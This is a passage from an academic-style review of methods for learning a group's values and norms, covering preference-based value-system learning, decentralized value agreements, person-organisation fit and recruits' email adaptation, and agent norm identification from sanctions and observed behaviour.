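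The same checks could change the result for the ward. Perhaps the third nurse double-checks everything because he doesn't want junior colleagues to get blamed for mistakes, and the program counted this as safety because loyalty to colleagues wasn't on its list. If his true weight for safety is 0.4, then the median, the mean and the midpoint are all 0.3, and the choice of $p$ no longer matters.

This procedure starts only when the program finds a noticeable difference between a member and the consensus. If the program wrongly places someone close to the consensus, nobody asks her anything. Checking a few members at random as well would help catch such errors.

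### Several value systems in one society

If the third nurse really gives safety 0.9, a newcomer who acts on a compromise of 0.47 will match none of her colleagues. She would do better to know that there are two camps and which nurses are in each.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* builds this into its definition of the value system of a society. The definition has three parts: a grounding that everyone shares, several sets of weights, and a rule that assigns each member to one of those sets. There can be as few as one set or as many as there are members. The researchers judge a result by two measures:

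- Representativeness is the share of a member's choices that the weights of his or her group predict, averaged over all members.
- Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups would disagree. If it is close to zero, at least two of the groups are practically the same.

More groups usually improve representativeness but reduce conciseness. The program looks for a high value of conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness). It assigns each member to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups, and repeats. It occasionally adds or removes a group at random to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

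The team tested the program on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The values were comfort, saving time and saving money. With three groups, the averages over ten runs were as follows.

| Travellers | Time | Money | Comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

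Business trips made up 23 per cent of the second group's travel but 9 per cent of travel overall, and shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the third group's travel but 8 per cent overall. The program wasn't given the purpose of the trips, so this is some evidence that the groups are real. But they may be groups of trips rather than people, since the same person might pay more for a faster trip to a meeting and take a cheap train to the shops.

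The evidence that this society needs several value systems is fairly weak. A single set of weights predicted 80.7 per cent of choices, and three sets predicted 84.5 per cent. The program always used as many groups as the researchers allowed. Their criterion favoured two groups, but they chose three because two hardly improved the predictions. A model that ignored the three values and treated all the travellers as one person matched 96.4 per cent of choices. It may have partly memorised them, since each traveller saw different trips. Still, its accuracy suggests that one set of weights fits badly at least partly because weighted sums of these values are too simple, not only because the travellers disagree.

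### Do members mean the same thing by a value?

Comparing the groups' weights makes sense only if the groups share a grounding. The program scored 100 per cent for coherence, which measures how well the learned grounding matches members' judgments about each value. But the researchers derived these judgments from the routes instead of asking the travellers, counting a cheaper route as better for saving money and a faster one as better for saving time. The score therefore shows only that the program learned the researchers' definitions, which the travellers may not share.

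Comfort is harder to define than saving money. The researchers called a route more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28 per cent of comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the program could rank either one as more comfortable. The researchers suspect this is why the single set of weights put almost all the weight on comfort. The program may therefore have counted some routes as more comfortable just because travellers chose them. Asking travellers which of two routes was more comfortable would have tested the assumption about comfort directly.

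*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to sequences of actions. The program also learns how each group would act, and collects more comparisons from members as it runs. In a simulated fire, 15 firefighters had five different sets of weights. The program found four or five groups and predicted 96.8 per cent of preferences, compared with 92.2 per cent for an existing method. In a driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups and predicted 90.8 per cent.

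These agents couldn't disagree about what a value means, because the researchers had given them all the same grounding. But a shared meaning can still be hard to learn. In the driving simulation, the meaning of comfort that the program learned matched the shared one in only 74.8 per cent of comparisons.

When people understand a value in conflicting ways, combining their meanings can produce one that nobody holds. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both put security first. One thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it, and the other wants strict gun control. If they rate carrying a gun at 1 and −1 for security, the average is 0, so carrying a gun would count as neither promoting nor harming the group's top value. Abia and colleagues suggest leaving a value out of the group's system when its meanings differ too much, or splitting it, for example into public and private security.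 Leaving it out would be odd here, since both people put security first.

### Agreements with limits

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, allow members to differ in both meanings and weights. Each member has a table that rates every option on every value. One man in their example gives driving his own car a low score for safety because he thinks he drives badly. Each member also sets limits on how far an agreement may depart from his or her table and weights. The method then works as follows:

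1. It links any two members whose tables and weights are close enough for both members' limits.
2. Each member's numbers move a little towards those of the linked members, and are also pulled back towards the member's original numbers.
3. It checks the limits again, drops links that now exceed them and adds new ones.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until everyone in each linked group has the same table and weights.

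No central program has to collect everyone's data, which could protect privacy. But in the experiments, every member could reach every other member in each round.

Each group ends up with the numbers that give its members the highest total utility. If a member originally gave value $j$ the weight $m_j$ and the group adopts $g_j$ instead, that member's utility is

$$-\sum_j\left(\frac{g_j-m_j}{1-m_j}\right)^2$$

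The more someone cares about a value, the smaller the denominator, and the more it costs that person to move.

If the nurses set narrow limits, the first two settle on a weight of about 0.23 for safety and the third keeps 0.9. If their limits are wide enough for all three to agree, the result is about 0.71. This is closer to the third nurse's weight than even the egalitarian compromise is, because someone at 0.9 loses so much by moving. He could exploit this by reporting 0.95, which would raise the result to about 0.89, close to the 0.9 he wants, provided that the others' limits still allowed it. The others can protect themselves only by setting narrow limits, but a member whose limits are too narrow reaches no agreement with anyone.

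Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation and on the European countries. The researchers set the limits themselves and gave every member the same ones, based on the distances between pairs of members. A limit at the first quartile, for example, is wider than a quarter of those distances.

| Limit | Groups in the energy consultation | Groups of European countries |
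|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

With the median limit, one group in the energy consultation ranked becoming a major supplier of sustainable energy first and another ranked it last, a disagreement that a single ranking would have hidden. The European countries split into a mainly western group and a mainly eastern one that also included Italy and Portugal. The paper describes the more religious group as rating divorce and adoption higher, but the labels are probably reversed, because the more religious countries generally rate both lower in the figures from Lera-Leri and colleagues.

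Members had higher utility in these groups than under a single compromise, as expected, because a smaller group's compromise can be closer to its members' values. Utility would be perfect if everyone were in a group of one, but there would be no agreement between members. The gain is useful only where different groups can have different policies. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different energy policies in different areas. A hospital ward, however, can't follow two procedures for the same patient.

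The members also don't talk to one another, so the third nurse can't explain what he has seen go wrong on other wards. Abia and colleagues compare calculated results with deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly, where people may hear arguments they had overlooked and compromise voluntarily. But deliberation takes time, and its result depends on who takes part. Members may also hide their doubts to preserve unanimity, or push one another towards more extreme positions. The nurses could use the calculation to find out where they differ, then discuss those differences in person.

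### Combining whole taxonomies

Weights are the easiest part of a value system to combine. Members can also disagree about which specific values belong under a general one in a value taxonomy, and combining their answers at different levels of the taxonomy can give different results.

Suppose three uHelp parents use the same taxonomy, in which the importance of fairness is the mean of the importance of reciprocity and the importance of fair treatment.

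| | Reciprocity | Fair treatment | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parent C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the parents take the median of their answers about fairness, its importance is 0.5. If they first take the medians for reciprocity and fair treatment and then use those to calculate the importance of fairness, it is 0. The three judges' votes on a retrial and on the grounds for it were inconsistent in the same way. Taking means at every level avoids the inconsistency, since the importance of fairness is 1/3 either way.

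That works only if everyone uses the same graph. Suppose parent C doesn't think fair treatment is a form of fairness. Recording this as a zero lowers the group's figure, while leaving it blank bases the figure on the other two parents alone. Splitting fairness into two values, as Abia and colleagues propose for security, would preserve both views. But under Osman and d'Inverno's rule, adding or removing a node can change the importance of every value above it, so the parents would have to agree on the graph before combining any numbers.

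## How do people learn an organisation's values when they join?

People who start a job have to work out what their colleagues value, and how much, without a list to consult. Organisational psychologists have studied recruits for decades, so more is known about them than about most other newcomers. But much of this research measures whether recruits share the organisation's values, which psychologists call person-organisation fit, rather than whether they understand those values.

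### Measuring the match

*People and Organizational Culture* (O'Reilly, Chatman and Caldwell, 1991) introduced a widely used measure of this match, the Organizational Culture Profile. It has 54 short statements, such as "fairness", "risk taking" and "paying attention to detail". A recruit sorts them into nine piles according to how much she wants each to be true of her workplace. She can put only two statements in the top pile and two in the bottom one, and twelve go in the middle. People who know the organisation well sort the same statements by how well each describes it, and the researchers average their answers. Her fit is the correlation between her sorting and this average.

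Suppose there were only five statements, and an accounting firm and two recruits, Ana and Ben, ranked them from 5 (highest) to 1.

| Statement | The firm | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying attention to detail | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Being competitive | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Being team oriented | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Risk taking | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With five ranked statements, the correlation is

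$$r=1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{20}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the recruit's rank and the firm's on statement $i$. Ana's differences are 2, 3, −1, −3 and −1. Their squares add up to 24, so her fit is −0.2. Ben's squared differences add up to 4, which gives him a fit of 0.8.

Sorting prevents Ana from calling everything important, as some people do when they rate values. The firm's profile comes from people who work there, not from its website, so it should be closer to the values they act on than to those the firm states. But the correlation treats every statement alike, so Ana's score doesn't show whether fairness is the one thing she would resign over. The firm's average can also hide two groups with different values. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, add that sorting takes too much effort for researchers to repeat often and can only detect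 values on the list.

O'Reilly and colleagues collected sortings from business students, accountants and government employees, and followed new accountants at large American firms. Recruits whose values fitted their firm's better were more satisfied and more committed to the firm a year later, and were less likely to have left after two years. Experienced accountants had described the firms, so recruits in a good mood couldn't raise their own fit scores by describing their employer favourably.

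In *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), Chatman studied 171 new auditors at eight accounting firms and found that the match between their values and the firm's could change after they joined. Auditors who took more part in activities meant to integrate them, such as spending time with a mentor or going to social events, ended up with values closer to the firm's. Taking part may have led them to adopt the firm's values, or auditors whose values were already moving that way may have been keener to take part.

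Later studies mostly found the same links, but the links are much stronger for how people feel than for what they do. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005) combined many studies in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* and estimated that person-organisation fit has a correlation of 0.44 with job satisfaction, but only −0.14 with actually leaving and 0.07 with overall performance. A recruit with poor fit may well be unhappy but still do her job about as well as anyone else.

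These are correlations, so fit may not be the cause. Someone who went to the same kind of university as the firm's partners might share their values and also get better assignments from them, and the assignments could explain her satisfaction. We also can't tell from a single score whether people like a match or just like certain workplaces. Ben and Ana might both be happier at a fair firm than at an unfair one, whatever they said about fairness.

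### Following recruits through their emails

A recruit adapts to her colleagues every day but sorts the statements only once or twice. To follow the daily adaptation, Srivastava and colleagues analysed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees of an American technology firm exchanged between 2009 and 2014. They compared how each person wrote with how her correspondents wrote to her.

Software sorted the words in every message into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. These categories mostly capture style. Two engineers fixing the same fault will use the same technical terms, but one may swear and the other may not. For each employee and month, the researchers calculated what share of the words she sent fell into each category, $O_l$, and the corresponding share for the words she received, $I_l$. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,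 which compares both sets of shares with their average, $M_l=(O_l+I_l)/2$:

$$JS=\frac12\sum_l O_l\log_2\frac{O_l}{M_l}+\frac12\sum_l I_l\log_2\frac{I_l}{M_l}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Her linguistic fit is $-\log JS$, which rises as the divergence falls.

For example, suppose there were only two categories, swear words and pronouns. If swear words make up 30 per cent of what a recruit receives and 10 per cent of what she sends, the divergence is about 0.047. If she raises her share to 20 per cent the next month, the divergence falls to about 0.010.

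The firm took care to hire people who would fit in, yet recruits' fit varied widely at the start. On average they wrote less like their correspondents than other employees did, but they reached the firm's average by the end of their first year. The departure of poorly fitting employees could explain some of this rise in the average, but not all of it, because fit also rose among the employees who were still at the firm when the study ended.

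Srivastava and colleagues paired each person who left the firm with someone who had arrived in the same month and stayed longer. Those whom the firm later dismissed had low fit from early on, and it kept falling. By the end, they wrote less like their colleagues than the average recruit does on arrival. Those who later resigned were at first indistinguishable from those who stayed. Their fit rose until about halfway through their time at the firm, then declined.

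Fit also predicted promotion and dismissal. Employees with high fit (95th percentile) had an estimated 48 per cent chance of becoming managers within three years, compared with about 32 per cent for median fit and 18 per cent for low fit (5th percentile). Employees with low fit had a 46 per cent chance of dismissal in that time, four times the figure for median fit.

How quickly recruits adapted in their first six months mattered, as well as their initial fit. Those who began with low fit but adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs than those who began with high fit and adapted slowly.

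The researchers conclude that early adaptation lowers the risk of dismissal but not of resignation. The conclusion about resignation is less certain. Faster adaptation and higher initial fit were also associated with fewer resignations, but the estimates, based on only 56 resignations, were too imprecise to rule out chance. A comparison among people who left supports the weaker claim that early fit matters more for dismissal than for resignation.

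It's also unclear what causes what. An employee who has accepted another job may stop bothering to write like her colleagues, in which case the decline results from her decision to leave. Someone whose manager has already given up on him may start to write more stiffly. Srivastava and colleagues compared employees with themselves over time, which rules out explanations based on fixed differences between people, such as education. But they say they cannot determine what caused the different paths.

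The measure also does not show who adapted to whom. Because the divergence is symmetric, a recruit's fit rises whether she starts to write like her colleagues or they start to write like her. One recruit is unlikely to change how a large department writes, but she could in a team of four.

A bigger problem for identifying values is that the study measured style. Employees at this firm matched one another most in how much they swore. The researchers suggest that tolerance of swearing can reflect an acceptance of aggression as a way of getting things done. That is possible, but a recruit could learn how much her colleagues swear without learning anything about what they value. People can also imitate a style they dislike, though the researchers think this is tiring to keep up.

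The employer also decided what counted as success, since it chose whom to promote and whom to dismiss. Suppose an engineer understands that her department puts speed before safety, keeps objecting to this and loses her job. She would count as having failed to adapt, even though she identified the group's values correctly.

### Sharing values and reading them

The engineer understands her department's values correctly but doesn't share them. In Osman and d'Inverno's notation, how far she shares them depends on how close her own values, $V_n$, are to the group's, $V_d$. How accurately she understands them depends on how close her view of the group's values, $V_{n>d}$, is to $V_d$. The Organizational Culture Profile normally measures how far recruits share the organisation's values, but its statements can also measure how accurately recruits understand those values if they sort the statements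 a second time to describe the organisation.

Suppose Ana thinks the accounting firm values attention to detail most, then teamwork, competitiveness, fairness and risk taking. Her ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the experienced staff. Ben thinks the order is teamwork, fairness, attention to detail, competitiveness and risk taking, and his ranking has a correlation of 0.2 with theirs.

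| | Sharing the firm's values | Reading them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Ben would count as the better recruit on the usual measure of fit, but Ana is much better at identifying the firm's values and could give a new colleague more useful advice about how to do well there.

In *The New Analytics of Culture*, Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020) distinguish value congruence, which is sharing an organisation's values, from perceptual congruence, which is reading them correctly. They report that value congruence predicts whether people stay. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* (2024) studies both, using surveys and emails from a technology firm. Employees who shared the organisation's values were less likely to resign, while those who read its values and norms correctly wrote more like their colleagues.

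This is because the two kinds of congruence matter on different occasions. An employee's own values matter most when she occasionally considers whether she belongs in the organisation and decides whether to stay. In everyday emails, she has to respond in a way her colleagues will accept, which depends more on how well she understands them.

This might also explain the two kinds of departure in the earlier email study. Employees who resigned could have understood what their colleagues expected but no longer shared the firm's values, while some of those who lost their jobs may never have worked out those expectations. But this explanation combines results from separate studies, and people who understand what their colleagues expect can also be dismissed.

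The division is also less clear in other data. *Multiple perspectives of congruence*, a study of 951 employees at 113 bank branches, found that sharing a workplace's values and reading them correctly were both related to satisfaction, commitment and intentions to leave. Intending to leave isn't the same as leaving, which may account for part of the difference. Misreading a workplace could also itself make people unhappy. If Ben expects praise for helping the team and his manager keeps praising the most competitive accountant, he may think of leaving even though he values competition more than teamwork.

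Perceiving an organisation's values accurately and sharing them also seem to change in different ways. In earlier work on this distinction, the researchers studied a company reorganisation that changed whom employees dealt with. Seeing how other people behaved affected employees' own behaviour and the accuracy of their perceptions, but had less effect on whether they shared the organisation's values. So a recruit can probably learn a group's values fairly soon by watching how its members behave, but may never come to share them.

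Measures of how well recruits read an organisation's values also have a weakness, because they treat colleagues' perceptions of those values as the correct answer. If everyone at the help desk wrongly believed that the others cared only about speed, a recruit who picked up this belief would score very highly. She would predict her colleagues' reactions well but still be wrong about what each of them values.

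### Watching, asking and getting it wrong

Recruits learn partly from what an organisation tells them, but they also look for information themselves. *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry* (Miller and Jablin, 1991) distinguishes seven ways of doing this. The table applies them to a recruit at the help desk who wants to know whether she may spend twenty minutes with a confused caller.

| Tactic | What she might do |
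|---|---|
| Open question | Ask her manager whether long calls are a problem |
| Indirect question | Remark that the last caller needed a lot of time, and wait for the reply |
| Third party | Ask a colleague what the manager thinks of long calls |
| Testing limits | Let a call run for twenty minutes and see what happens |
| Disguised conversation | Joke about slow callers and notice who laughs |
| Observation | Watch how a respected colleague deals with a confused caller |
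| Surveillance | Listen to what the manager says to others about their calls |

Miller and Jablin argue that a recruit's choice of tactic depends on the social risk. Asking openly gets the quickest answer, but it can make her look ignorant or suggest that she wants permission to be slow. The more embarrassing the question, the more likely she is to use a less direct tactic.

Studies of recruits broadly support this. *Organizational Socialization as a Learning Process* (Ostroff and Kozlowski, 1992) found that newcomers relied most on watching others, then on talking to colleagues and supervisors. *Newcomer Information Seeking* (Morrison, 1993) found that new accountants tended to ask about technical matters but to learn other things, such as norms, by watching. A recruit can ask how to log a call without embarrassment, but asking whether honesty really matters here sounds like an accusation.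 However, these studies rely on recruits' reports of their own behaviour, and people may not notice how much they learn by watching.

An organisation's rewards deserve particular attention. Schein thinks leaders teach a group its values mainly through what they pay attention to and measure, how they react to crises, and whom they reward, promote or dismiss. The help desk's monthly bonus suggests that speed matters. If the manager then promotes someone who never wins the bonus but whom callers ask for by name, the recruit has reason to think that speed isn't all that counts. She needs several such cases, because the person promoted may have been the only applicant.

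A new employee can't tell by watching whether her colleagues check every caller's identity twice because they care about privacy or because they fear the manager. If she asks them, a question about a particular case, such as "Why did you refuse to talk to his daughter?", is less likely than a general one to get an answer taken from the organisation's website.

Breaking a rule can be more informative than either. Suppose the recruit discusses a bill with the caller's daughter, and a colleague takes the recruit aside afterwards. She learns that there is a norm, how seriously her colleagues take it and often why they have it, since people tend to give a reason when they correct someone. If the colleague says that a man once got his ex-wife's new address this way, the recruit can apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't cover. She learns less if nobody objects, because her colleagues may not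 have noticed or may have decided to let a beginner off.

Mistakes are risky, however, because colleagues watch recruits most closely in the first months. The email study found that adapting slowly in this period is also risky. A recruit can reduce the risk of mistakes by testing small things first, or by learning from the mistakes of others who joined at the same time. In a hospital or a fire service, some mistakes are too dangerous to make even once.

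Nearly all of this evidence comes from people in paid jobs. A new uHelp member has no manager or mentor, and she meets only the members who answer her requests. If she asks for help too often, the others may stop volunteering, and she could assume they are just busy that week. Srivastava and colleagues expect their findings to extend to less formal groups, such as children in a school class, but their data come from one firm. New members of voluntary communities probably have to rely more on asking questions, because they receive fewer corrections.

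### Training firefighters in a department's values

*Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes using simulations to teach firefighters their organisation's values. One attraction of this approach is that recruits can make dangerous mistakes safely. The proposal starts from the point that following rules and procedures is not enough in an emergency. A firefighter who meets a situation the rules don't cover needs to know what her department would want, and departments differ.

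Osman says the method is similar to the one her team uses with doctors at Hospital del Mar. That method judges an action by its likely outcomes. If comfort matters most, for example, an action that leaves the patient suffering counts as badly aligned. The program can also assess a whole sequence of actions. In both settings, the aim is to show people which values their possible actions would promote and let them decide for themselves.

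This example, with invented scores, shows how feedback could depend on the department. A recruit arrives at a burning building and can go in at once or prepare her equipment first. The program scores each action on professionalism and on proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible.

| | Go in at once | Prepare equipment first |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Proximity | 0.8 | −0.1 |
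| Total for a department with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| Total for a department with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

A recruit who goes in at once would score poorly in the first department and well in the second. If she sees only the totals, she learns which action to choose in this fire. If she also sees the separate scores and weights, she can learn why, which should help her more in the next fire.

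The hospital study didn't use outcomes to judge autonomy, and a fire department might not want to use them to judge obedience to the commander either. Judged by outcomes, a recruit who ignores an order and saves someone could get full marks for the rescue despite violating a value her department takes very seriously.

Osman reports no results from recruits. A convincing trial would compare recruits who had this training with others who had the usual kind, on fires that neither group had practised. Even if the first group did clearly better, they might only have learned to recognise the department's values. To test whether they had come to share those values, researchers could ask them to sort value statements before the training and again some months later, and assure them that the department wouldn't see their answers.

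## How can an artificial agent learn the values of an organisation it joins?

A program that joins an organisation has much the same evidence as a human recruit, but it may lack the recruit's experience of other workplaces. Its designers therefore have to decide what counts as evidence and how the program should draw conclusions from it. Most of the research concerns norms. Researchers have built programs that work out which rules a group follows, and one can then ask which values those rules serve.

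### The newcomer's evidence

Suppose the electricity company adds a program to its help desk to take calls alongside the staff. The program can read the staff handbook, watch how its colleagues deal with callers, and notice what they praise or criticise in one another. It can also listen to the reasons people give and ask questions.

Reading the handbook takes the least effort, but *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives reasons why a newcomer can't rely on being told the norms. Some norms are implicit, and norms change. The newcomer and the members may not share a vocabulary, and a member may deliberately mislead the newcomer.

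Colleagues' actions are the most plentiful evidence of an organisation's values, but the same action can come from conviction, habit or fear of the manager. Praise and criticism show which actions people care about enough to react to. The reasons people give for an action can link it directly to a value, if they are sincere. Asking questions lets the agent choose what it learns about, but takes up colleagues' time.

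Bayes' rule offers a way to combine these kinds of evidence. Suppose the program wants to know whether the desk prizes speed or care, and starts by treating the two as equally likely. It expects colleagues to praise fast, careless work with probability 0.8 if the desk prizes speed and 0.3 if it prizes care, and to criticise such work otherwise. It then sees two employees receive praise for fast, careless work and a third receive a rebuke. The probability that the desk prizes speed is now

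$$\frac{0.5\times0.8^2\times0.2}{0.5\times0.8^2\times0.2+0.5\times0.3^2\times0.7}=\frac{0.064}{0.0955}\approx0.67$$

It was 0.88 after the two praises alone. The rebuke lowers it a lot because a desk that values speed would rarely criticise fast work.

The result depends on figures that the program must get from another source. If polite staff would praise careless work half the time even at a desk that prizes care, the same three events give speed a probability of only 0.51. If instead the handbook puts care first, so that the program starts with a probability of 0.7 for care, it ends up at 0.47 for speed.

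The calculation also treats the three reactions as independent. If they all came from one manager, they are better evidence about her than about the desk. And if she praises people because they are her friends, the program will still divide the probability between speed and care, because those are the only explanations on its list.

### Working backwards from sanctions

A sanction is an act of punishment or disapproval, such as a fine or an angry look. Savarimuthu and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, use sanctions to find out what a group prohibits. They simulate a park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and where a few agents shout at those who litter. A newcomer sees the shouting but doesn't know the reason for it. It proceeds as follows:

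1. It records what the agents around it do.
2. When one agent sanctions another, it retrieves the last few things the sanctioned agent did.
3. It calculates how often each action, or sequence of actions, appears in these records.
4. It keeps those that appear often enough as candidate norms.
5. It asks another agent about the candidates, one at a time.

In the worked example, the newcomer has seen ten sanctions and looks at the three actions before each. Eating and littering appear in all ten records, and walking appears in four. Littering comes directly after eating in all ten, and eating comes directly after littering in five. A threshold of 50 per cent leaves four candidates: bans on eating, on littering, and on each of the two sequences.

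Eating is a candidate for prohibition only because the agents in these records had all eaten as well as littered. The newcomer asks a neighbour whether the park prohibits eating, hears that it doesn't, and then asks about littering. Savarimuthu and colleagues have the newcomer look for candidates before asking because a full list of a society's norms could be long and mostly irrelevant. They also think a newcomer with some evidence of its own is harder to deceive, though they accept that the neighbour could still lie.

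Without help, the newcomer could rule out eating if it also looked at agents who weren't sanctioned. If many of them eat and put their rubbish in a bin, eating can't be the offence. This comparison is even more useful for obligations, where the offence is a failure to act. A waiter may shout at a customer who ordered, ate, paid and left. None of those actions is wrong. The customer's offence was failing to tip, which the newcomer can discover only by looking at customers the waiter didn't shout at.

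In one run with 100 agents, four of which punished littering, every agent had identified the norm by the 91st round when agents could ask only the punishers, and after seven rounds when they could ask anyone who knew the norm. A mistaken belief could spread just as fast through hearsay, because each agent takes the word of a single neighbour.

Savarimuthu and colleagues also let agents move between four parks. In one park, both kinds of punisher (one for littering, one for eating) had left by about round 463, and by round 560 no agent there believed in either norm. Some believers had moved away, and others had stopped seeing sanctions and dropped the norms. Dropping a norm is sensible if the group has given it up. But sanctions also stop when everyone obeys, as the researchers acknowledge, and their newcomer can't tell these cases apart. If nobody at the help desk ever gives a caller's address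 to a stranger, nobody is reprimanded for it, and the program could miss one of the desk's firmest rules.

### Learning from obedience as well

Cranefield and colleagues treat both obedience and violation as evidence. They represent what agents do as movement through a network of states, and list every possible norm of a few simple kinds, such as "never enter this state" or "after this state, go to that one next". The newcomer compares each candidate with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. After each observation it updates the odds:

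$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{norm})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{no norms})}$$

The calculation depends partly on sanctions. In the experiments, members notice 99 per cent of violations and punish 99 per cent of those they notice. An agent also has a 1 per cent chance at each step of being punished for an unrelated reason, such as spite. If an agent does something that a candidate norm forbids and a sanction follows, the odds that the norm exists rise about 98-fold; if no sanction follows, they fall to about a fiftieth of their previous value.

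These factors are large because the society is strict. If members noticed only half of all violations and punished half of those, a sanction would raise the odds about 26-fold, and an unpunished violation would lower them by only a quarter. A newcomer therefore needs some idea of how often members notice and punish violations before it can interpret the absence of a sanction.

The program can also learn from employees' choices. Suppose there are four equally easy ways to settle a caller's problem, and two of them involve talking to a relative. If a norm forbids this and staff obey it 99 per cent of the time, an employee picks each of the other two ways with probability 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/4, or about 0.50. Without the norm, the probability is 0.25. Each call settled without talking to a relative therefore roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists, even if nobody mentions it. But the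 program has to know the employee's aim and the alternatives open to him. If it didn't know that he could have talked to a relative, it would learn nothing when he didn't.

Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with one that mines sanctions and with an earlier one that looks for states agents always reach or always avoid. The table shows the results after 20 observations. Precision is the share of the newcomer's plans that obey the real norms, and recall is the share of permitted plans that it recognises as permitted.

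| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian method: precision, recall | Mining of sanctions: precision, recall | States reached or avoided: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The older methods did badly because they inferred so many norms that almost nothing seemed permitted. The comparison probably favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated agents chose their plans exactly as it assumes and all the norms were of the kinds it can express. Even so, about a third of the newcomer's plans broke a norm, which would be far too many in a hospital.

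It is less clear how much the sanctions contributed. According to the paper's discussion of its results, sanctions raised the newcomer's precision but lowered its recall when agents often broke the norms. The conclusion, however, states that sanctions substantially improve recall.

### Learning norms that nobody enforces

Agents can learn norms without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) had agents learn norms in a simulated orchard where nobody punishes anyone. The agents collect apples, which grow more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. For example, nobody may take apples from another agent's territory, and cleaners must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

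The newcomer assumes that the other agents pursue their own interests but share a set of norms. An agent that walks past ripe apples on someone else's land is acting against its own interests, which suggests that it is following a norm. For each of 68 candidate norms, the newcomer calculates how an agent would plan if it followed that norm. It then raises or lowers the norm's probability according to how well those plans match what the agents do. Once a norm's probability reaches 0.95, the newcomer adopts it.

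After 300 steps, the new agent had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average. Earlier methods, which learn habits by trial and error, needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real, down from 47 per cent a quarter of the way through. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only about one in seventeen of the norms the new agent adopted was real.

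The false norms had two main causes. First, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55 per cent polluted, so no agent had ever moved when it was that dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden. Second, the newcomer assessed each candidate norm separately, so it adopted several overlapping versions of the same rule with different thresholds. A program at the help desk could easily make the first mistake. If no caller has ever asked to speak to the manager at night, it might conclude that staff are not allowed to put such a call through.

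The newcomer also missed one real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. People make allowances for duties that are hard to carry out. Nurses who are too busy to sit with a frightened patient may still believe they should, and may say so with regret. The newcomer had no way to use that kind of evidence.

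Duties that belong to one role are harder to learn than rules that everyone follows. In another experiment, six agents shared three roles, and a beginner replaced each agent that died. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since every agent obeyed it in view of all the others. Obligations weren't reliably passed on even when agents lived for 600 steps. A beginner had only one other agent in its role to learn from, and an agent that was unsure about an obligation often gave up halfway through it. An organisation that wants a program to take over a specialist's job should perhaps let it watch more than one specialist.

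All these programs choose from a fixed list of candidates written in a formal language. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that large language models could loosen this restriction, because they can judge whether behaviour complies with a rule written in ordinary English, or translate a written policy into a formal one. A model given the organisation's handbook could also supply the starting probabilities.

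A language model would bring expectations from the many other workplaces described in its training data, and these could be hard to separate from what it learns on the job. One could test this by placing the same model in two simulated help desks that have identical handbooks but reward different things, speed at one and care at the other. If it gave the same advice about a new case at both, it would be relying on its expectations.

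### From norms to values

A program that has learned the help desk's norms still has to work out what they are for, and one way is to look at their effects. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) hold that a norm is aligned with a value if it leads to outcomes that are good by that value's standard. An agent can estimate these outcomes by formal analysis or by simulating the group with the norm in force.

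Suppose that in a simulation of 1,000 calls, the second identity check reduces the number of impostors who obtain someone's details from five to one and makes the average call 40 seconds longer. The check then promotes privacy but works against speed. Osman and d'Inverno describe similar work by Sierra and colleagues, who treat values as preferences between states of the world and ask whether norms move the world towards the preferred states. Montes and Sierra use this measure to search for the norms that best promote given values.

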